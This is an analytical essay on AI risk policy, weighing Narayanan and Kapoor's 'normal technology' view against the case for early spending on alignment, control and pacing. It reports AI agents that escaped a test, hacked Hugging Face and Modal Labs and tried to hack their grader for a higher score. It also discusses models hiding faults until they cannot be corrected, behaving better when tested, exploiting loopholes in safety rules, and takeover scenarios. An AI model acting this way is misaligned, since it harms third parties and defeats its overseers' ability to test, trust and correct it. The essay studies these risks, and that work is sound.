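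Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually rather than in a single leap. They assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence that it won't. That is a sensible starting point, but the history of earlier technologies can't show that AI will follow their pattern, because that history would be the same even if AI were about to break it.

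### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the literature on superintelligence focuses on intelligence when it should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, mostly because they have better knowledge and tools rather than greater innate intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people might lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems first become more capable, and the capable systems then acquire power, after which people can no longer correct them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but want people to stop capable systems from acquiring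 power by limiting what those systems can reach and do.

They are optimistic about this partly because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who are themselves using AI. They think human experts in many fields already perform close to the limit that chance imposes, unlike in chess, where fast calculation decides the game and machines easily beat people. Two of their predictions could test this: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by experiments in which people only changed a stated opinion or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. That complaint is reasonable, but it makes the prediction about persuasion hard to refute, because no ethics committee would let researchers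 talk people into doing themselves serious harm.

If power comes from tools, an agent with a company's passwords, payment systems and cloud account has some of the company's power, however intelligent it is. So the argument depends on people being careful about what they give agents access to. Narayanan and Kapoor thought they would be, because a system must first prove itself on small tasks. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had concluded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

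### If AI turns out to be normal

Suppose a government prepares for superintelligence and AI turns out to be more like electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor would then expect harms such as entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in some occupations, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and more inequality. All of these come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. If the government had restricted powerful models to a few approved companies, it would have made several of these harms worse. It would also have left everyone exposed to the same flaws, much as in the 2000s, when worms spread on a huge scale because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only the approved companies' own researchers would have the deep access to advanced models that safety research needs.

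Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that trusting a model, rather than its users, to make decisions about safety leads companies to give AI systems ever more access and autonomy, which increases the power that the restrictions were supposed to contain. For example, a chatbot could better judge whether a request was malicious if it could read the user's search history, so the company has a reason to give it that information.

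They therefore want policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
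- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI;
- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators rather than one.

They think the first three groups of measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That is possible for some of its measures, since a legislature can merge its regulators again, but nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

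### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, and he wrote that he could understand a plan for governments to stop companies from selling AI products that were too dangerous. He called such rules "extraordinary" but didn't say exactly what he meant by the word. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they defined the word by three features.

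Extraordinary interventions tend to be precautionary, restricting people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm. They also tend to burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government stops a company from releasing a useful tool because criminals might misuse it, and to bypass the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure need not have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a precautionary measure more extraordinary if something less restrictive would deal with the same risk. They rank voluntary model testing before release low on the scale, describe export controls on chips as modest, and rank licences for each new model and bans on open models much higher.

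The marks are useful, but they fit misuse better than loss of control. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, it is fair to say that the company is not directly responsible. When a company's own agents break out of a test and attack another business, no criminal is involved, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. A rule about how companies contain their agents would therefore burden those responsible. If a legislature passed it after such incidents, it would have none of the three marks. So someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about extraordinary interventions and still support strict containment rules for AI companies.

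### Uranium and encryption

Nuclear nonproliferation is the obvious precedent for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. It required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Narayanan and Kapoor think it was at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no physical bottleneck for AI like the one for nuclear weapons. The main techniques are widely known, and they think rivals, especially governments, can match the best models within months. As training gets cheaper, a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to keep tightening its rules. It might start by requiring a licence for the largest models, then ban open models, then limit who can use closed ones over the internet, and perhaps restrict where AI researchers may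 travel to work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who want such powers to say in advance where they would stop. They also point out that the nuclear regime did not have to be rebuilt every few years, whereas new digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep appearing.

Chips are physical objects, and training an advanced model takes a great many of them, so controlling chips can slow down a country that wants to build the best model. But it can do little about a good model that somebody has already published, because anyone can copy the file, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it did.

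Narayanan and Kapoor draw a warning about overreach from the 1990s. The American government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate in secret. It imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

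They don't claim that history always favors freedom, and they mention that terrorist bombings after the invention of dynamite led governments to expand surveillance, which society accepted. The encryption case shows how much a country can lose by restricting a technology that has both good and bad uses. But officials were able to reverse that mistake, and did so within a few years. If a government wrongly allowed the release of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, it would have no comparable way to reverse its mistake.

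### Tools that find software flaws

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a society coping without restrictions comes from computer security. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software many strange inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works through the paths a piece of code could take. Both have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Defenders still got more out of them, because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing and could repair the flaws they found.

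The wider transition was rough. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think government help with security might well have reduced the harm. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either, so they call for funding and planning. They want experts to use AI to attack the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and governments, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. They also want bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws, to cover far more than technology companies' products.

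For biological attacks, they focus on what an attacker must do after getting the information, which is to obtain materials, use specialised equipment, and apply practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. So they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, AI tools that assess which new compounds are riskiest, and tests in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous with AI's help. Each of these would also hinder an attacker who doesn't use AI.

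The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but incomplete. A fuzzer only finds flaws, and a person must work out how to exploit them, whereas an agent can find a flaw, break in and move on to the next machine. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and consider the matter urgent. They say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as hacking, while remaining mediocre in others. Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, is more hopeful. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, he argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, although he expects governments to turn open models into powerful cyberweapons. He recently co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

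### What a few months might buy

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get. They conclude that if restrictions provide only a few months' delay, the urgent task is to prepare for when it ends.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is right, but a delay of a few months can still help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals and utilities repair 5 percent of their serious flaws each month. If a new capability reaches attackers four months later, a fifth of those flaws will already be fixed. If nobody is repairing anything, the delay achieves nothing. Delay therefore helps a government more if it also spends on resilience, and the two policies need not compete. They come close to saying this, since they think that testing models before release, done well, could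 give defenders time to prepare.

The effect of delaying a new model's release depends on who has to wait. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that skilled attackers will modify open models rather than use closed ones, where a company can watch and block them. If so, withholding a new closed model from everyone mainly deprives defenders. That is a good objection to a general ban on release, but not to giving hospitals and software companies the model first.

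Some people want to delay the building of more capable systems. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the world should probably slow down now and use the time to build up security, governance and risk management. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The argument that open models will catch up in a few months does not answer him, because the danger he describes would first appear in the most advanced systems, inside the companies building them. A better answer would be that a rival might not slow down, or that his odds are far too high.

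### Sincere warnings and neglected defences

After an Anthropic employee's resignation brought warnings of extinction to a wide public, people argued over whether the warnings were true or a cynical marketing trick. In the autumn of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the people giving the warnings were sincere but wrong, and that the warnings were making AI safety harder to achieve.

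Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the people they were criticising that something is badly wrong with how much societies spend on protection from catastrophe. They credited effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good, with drawing attention to the problem. Governments had failed to prepare for pandemics despite years of warnings. Computer security was worse, because specialists had hardly tried to model a catastrophe. Ordinary insurance keeps the losses from everyday attacks manageable, but markets are bad at pricing rare disasters, and in 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London would not cover severe attacks backed by a state. Since before the recent advances in AI, Narayanan had been telling his Princeton students that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. For the same reason, he and Kapoor found Amodei's claim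 that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet somewhat hyperbolic in its wording but thought the possibility deserved study.

Their view is therefore a case for spending more, though many readers take it as a case against worrying. They think governments are "drastically underinvesting" in protection against AI's risks, and their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, so most of the money should go to fixing them. Their main disagreement with people who warn of extinction is about what to spend the money on.

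The spending Kapoor and Narayanan recommend has also changed since 2025, and they now call for investment specifically in controlling AI agents. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that people use the tools. They still expect an extra dollar to do more good on control than on alignment research, and the AI Futures Project disagrees. But spending on control addresses the risk that AI systems will act against their operators' wishes, and stronger hospitals and power grids would not make it unnecessary.

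### Catastrophic, not existential

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal reaches a similar position, though its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI. They have spent much of their careers separating what they see as the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from the apocalyptic claims of environmentalists. That work taught them to examine each supposed path to disaster closely, and they usually find that a new risk looks much like older ones and calls for less sweeping remedies than either side suggests.

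They think the debate about AI pays far too much attention to extinction. Their main example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to rule out ways AI might wipe out humanity. RAND excluded nuclear war because there are not enough warheads to kill everybody, though there may be enough to kill billions. It left open the possibility of AI secretly making enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. They wonder why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. Their more important objection is that a war that kills billions is unthinkable whether or not anyone survives, so extinction is the wrong standard for deciding what deserves attention.

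This argument is convincing about nuclear war, and it gives a government ample reason to spend on preventing AI-assisted attacks without first settling whether extinction is possible. It is less convincing about loss of control, which could be permanent even if everyone survived.

They also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people describe a model as misaligned both when it follows instructions, as in helping to make a bioweapon, and when it breaks them, as in hacking a website to find an answer. But the first case is misuse, and separating the two, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, removes most of the confusion. The stronger argument is that every prominent incident has involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. That should reassure customers, but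 it is less reassuring for a company like Hugging Face, which suffered a real attack from somebody else's test.

### Does "it helps anyway" mean no special money?

If ordinary measures would help against an AI takeover as well as against everyday harms, it is tempting to conclude that nobody needs to pay for work on takeover in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw this conclusion, but others do, and the Argument from Human Frailty, introduced earlier in connection with Pinker, is the most careful version of it. By frailty, Swoboda and colleagues mean human limitations of every kind, including ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, and the similar failings of organisations. They set the argument out like this, in slightly simplified wording:

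1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the existential risk by reducing those frailties.
4. People have reason to spend money on reducing them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

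The conclusion, that there is indeed little need, follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

As described earlier, Premise 1 is either false or true of every technological accident. Swoboda and colleagues think its defenders can fairly count careless delegation to AI agents as a frailty, but the more things count as frailties, the less the premise helps in deciding what to fix.

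Premise 2 is true in a sense, but the reduction may be small. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being careless. The chance that at least one is careless is 89 percent. If a training programme halves each laboratory's chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless falls only to 65 percent. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. The leading experts Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, which suggests that humanity may struggle to identify the risk, let alone manage it.

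Premise 4 is hard to deny, and Swoboda and colleagues accept it. But people may have a reason to spend and still not do it. Narayanan and Kapoor's autumn essay is largely about precautions that everyone had reason to take but hardly anyone paid for.

Premise 5 is the weakest. Besides the reply already described, Swoboda and colleagues say that anyone who thinks society lacks the resources to work on both frailties and takeover scenarios has to show it. There is also an economic objection. A security programme for power grids might cost $10 million and prevent $8 million of ordinary losses. A government that counts only those losses will not buy it, but it should if the programme also lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by an amount worth $5 million. So even a measure that serves both purposes may be worth its cost only when the rarer danger is counted, and a budget that leaves that danger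 out will be too small.

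## The case for spending heavily before the danger is proven

People who would spend heavily on loss of control agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals and power grids need better defences. But they think the risk of a takeover needs money of its own, and that a government that waits for proof of the danger will get it too late. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and they may succeed soon.
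2. Nobody can yet show that such systems would stay under human control.
3. If people lost control of such a system for good, they would get no second attempt.
4. The research and institutions that could prevent this take years to build.
5. Therefore the money has to come before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

To reach step 5, they also have to assume that spending can lower the risk and that proof would come too late to act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs eight years to set up a competent inspectorate, and that convincing proof would arrive three years before the danger. If the government waits for proof, the inspectorate will be ready five years too late. If proof came ten years before the danger, the government could safely wait. The argument is only about when to spend, so it supports an early budget of $10 million as much as one of $10 billion.

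Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) defends most of these steps against about a dozen objections. Bengio replies to people who think AGI is decades away that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years to put in place. Until ChatGPT was released, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought abilities like that were decades away. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

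Bengio also thinks that people who say there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply similar reasoning to law in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to prevent human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing prevention when the harm could be irreversible. They admit that lawyers still dispute what exactly the principle requires.

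The principle doesn't specify how much to spend, and delay can do irreversible harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bengio answers that a medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everybody dying, and that he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. His argument is convincing if the risk is substantial, but much less so if it is one in a billion.

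### Why nobody can promise control

Engineers choose how an AI system learns rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns is too complicated for them to read. According to Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, this makes AI unlike other engineering. A company can build a more powerful model without understanding models any better, whereas building a better aeroplane requires understanding more about flight. The essay also compares a well-behaved model to a psychopath who knows what people consider wrong, doesn't care, and acts as if he did when it suits him. Good test results therefore can't prove that a system shares its developers' aims.

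Bengio describes how a system could go wrong even while following its instructions. Its developers give it a main goal, *G*, and a safety rule, *S*, which they can only state approximately because nobody can list everything unacceptable. Unless the system can easily achieve *G* under every reading of *S*, it has to search for a reading that lets it, much as lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. For example, a company might tell an agent to raise sales by 20 percent without lying to customers. If demand is weak, the agent may look for true statements that mislead them. Legislators can close loopholes after companies find them, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence.

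Bengio argues that companies often profit from harm to other people, in reply to those who say companies have every reason to build AI that behaves well. One of his examples is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The case supports his argument even better than he suggests, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug agency, refused to approve thalidomide while it was on sale in other countries, which she could do because the agency already existed.

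The inability to guarantee control of an AI system is weak evidence of danger when nobody has built the system yet. In 1900, nobody could have shown that airliners would be safe. The lack of a method for control becomes more worrying as companies get closer to building the system, so the speed of their progress matters a lot.

### How fast it could happen

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can pay for remedies as AI's effects appear. The AI Futures Project, which in 2025 expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, disputes their reasons.

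AI Futures argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, but doctors started typing treatment plans into ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a plan still chooses the treatment, so these figures don't show that anyone has handed over control. But they show that employees can bring AI into a cautious organisation without waiting for its approval, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on that caution.

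AI Futures also doubts that there are strict limits on how fast AI can learn about the real world. Self-driving cars took two decades of trials, but teenagers learn to drive in months. AI Futures attributes the difference to how much data current systems need, which could change. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Some things also take time to learn, however clever the learner is. Researchers need five years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period.

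Software research involves fewer such waits, so much of the disagreement is about AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that soon after such systems exist, people will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to produce the next, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If the problems stay equally hard, the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, so any number of them fit into two years. If the problems become twice as hard each time, every generation takes 12 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that already delegates a growing share of its AI development to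 AI. It says that full self-improvement hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

AI Futures agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually, but thinks that gradual change can still be fast enough to be dangerous.

AI Futures answers the objection that superintelligence is a confused idea by citing a 2017 parody that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though a long thin snake is larger by one measure and smaller by another. Similarly, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

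This shows that the word can have a meaning, but not that machines will get that far. AI Futures disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting political events. It argues that someone in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, and that exceptional amateurs and then teams of them have since done better. That is a good reason not to put the limit exactly at today's best, though successive records can also approach a limit. AI Futures admits that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement. Bengio relies on a weaker claim. He says that an AI system would only have to match the best human AI researchers, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once.

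AI Futures argues for preparing even if the danger were 25 or 50 years away. It notes that doctors could have kept antibiotics effective by prescribing fewer of them decades ago. But those doctors would have known what to do, whereas early money for AI safety helps only if there is something useful to spend it on.

### What the money would buy

Proponents mostly want to pay for five things:

- alignment research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
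- outside evaluators who check how companies train and use their models;
- public agencies with the staff and authority to test models;
- ways to verify that rival companies and countries are keeping an agreement;
- the option to slow development if that becomes necessary.

A July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the last two. Its signatories included more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their only request, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They named no sum and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers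 urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, didn't ask anyone to stop. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported in 2025 that over 50,000 people had called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

The employees wanted public help because companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them might prefer that everybody slowed down. A promise to slow down is worth little unless rivals can check it, and no single company has much reason to pay for checking tools that would benefit all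 of them. That makes research on verification a natural use of public money.

Bengio describes one possible tool, advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen. Few companies are involved in making such chips, so governments might be able to require this restriction. He concedes that the scheme could fail if someone found a way to train powerful models with far less computing power, and that it wouldn't be enough if thieves could steal finished models.

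Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), saying that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, every leading company should give outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, the kind of access that employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. This would need governments' support, because some forms of coordination face legal obstacles. Third, democracies should try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and check that they keep them.

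Most of all, Amodei wanted an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei favours acting early, but his point about weak models means that some kinds of research can be funded too soon as well as too late.

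In November, Amodei added public testing and set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block a model's training as well as its release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, who are probably harder to replace than money, to safety and security and planned to move more than 100 others.

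International coordination looks hardest to achieve by spending money. Amodei wants to coordinate with China but also to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. A government that sees a safety agreement this way is unlikely to accept inspections under it.

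A government can fund some of these measures without being sure about the risk of AI takeover. Good testers would also catch a model that helps people make bioweapons, and alignment research makes ordinary products more reliable. Verification tools are worth much less unless somebody eventually wants to slow AI development. Slowing down needs the strongest evidence because it is the only measure that directly deprives people of the benefits of better AI.

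### Is there really no second attempt?

If people lose control permanently, they can't try again. But the argument for spending early also assumes that they won't have learned enough from smaller failures to prevent the permanent one. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect flawed systems to fail at minor tasks first.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave them some support, because there was a warning and people noticed it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to get a higher score on their test. Amodei says they also tried to hack the grader that was marking them. Nobody was hurt, and he says the economic damage was minimal. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that he later said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down.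 In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate.

People who worry about takeover reply that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. When a weak system breaks the rules, its developers catch it and retrain it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to behave well until nobody can correct it. Developers who release whichever model passes their tests might then be selecting the one that hides its faults best. AI Futures therefore wants to be ready for a world with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

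Suppose that a safety method that works on one generation of models has a 90 percent chance of working on the next. The chance that it still works after five generations is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If the method fails visibly, researchers can replace it, and the sceptics are right that people will learn as they go. But if it first fails on a system that can hide the failure and resist correction, people will wrongly keep trusting the method because it worked before.

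People also have to act on what early failures teach them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that AI Futures says was untested. This was the kind of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect early on. It was easy to see and to stop, and X briefly took Grok down. But millions of people went on asking it questions when it came back, which gives little reason to think that an embarrassing failure makes people careful about using a system.

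The sceptics' case would be stronger if harm from AI incidents grew slowly enough for each repair to come before the next serious accident, or if repairs made on weaker models kept working on stronger ones. It would also be stronger if models behaved no better in tests than in real use, or if one team could reliably find a bad goal that another had secretly trained into a model. The opposite results would favour the people who worry about takeover, especially if models behaved better when they could tell they were being tested, or if repairs suddenly stopped working as models became more capable. Researchers can look for much of this evidence in existing models at little cost compared with slowing the whole industry, so both sides have a reason to fund the work. Even good results would leave some doubt, because nobody can test a superintelligence in advance.

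### Warning while building

Many of the people who signed the July statement are building the systems it warned about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The question has some force, because Amodei's own essay says a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader ahead.

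Others think Anthropic is doing too little. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company is racing to superintelligence to set an example, that its racing encourages rivals to race too, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate".

Amodei defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and makes others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says he would stop if he concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

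You can consistently think a race is dangerous and still join it if you believe others would run it anyway and less carefully. But every competitor can say the same, which helps keep the race going. We can't tell from their motives whether any of the numbered premises is true. Bengio, Druzin and the state lawmakers make much the same argument without running an AI company, and Bengio notes that many people who want to speed up have money at stake too.

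Self-interest matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how much of its research AI now does. It is also a reason to look closely at remedies that a company proposes for its whole industry. Amodei does want outsiders to check and enforce the rules, and he is asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is so far only trying out a 14-day wait.

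## Whether the odds of catastrophe are known well enough to set a budget

How much to spend before anyone has proved the danger depends partly on how likely it is. People who work on AI often state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and these estimates vary widely. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was giving a personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss,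 while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent and calls that absurdly high. Yann LeCun thinks an asteroid strike is more likely, according to New Humanist.

Some doubt that anyone can know the odds. The newsletter Big Technology accepts that the fear is sincere but calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

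### Three grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they examine the three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: the frequency of past events, a model, and judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is perfect. By 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions,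 the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these whether anybody can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should come. They can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalents for AI rest on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs and the assumption that AGI would need about as much. Even if both were right, they would not show how likely AGI is to escape human control.

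It is still possible to build a model from guesses, as Bates did in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. His main point is that an average misleads when the guesses range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is one in 1,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is one in two. The average is about 5 percent, though the true risk is probably some fifty times lower. A budget based on expected losses should still use the average, because the bad case accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. But research that showed which case we are in could be worth a great deal.

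That leaves judgement as the way to estimate the odds. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with forecasting training and good records, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent among the specialists and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The middle half of the specialists ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everybody.

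AI as Normal Technology uses a thought experiment to show why forecasters' track records wouldn't help a government decide whose estimates to trust. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives one in 100 to an event whose true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in 100, and then by very little. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which squares each error. For ε = 0.01, that means about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

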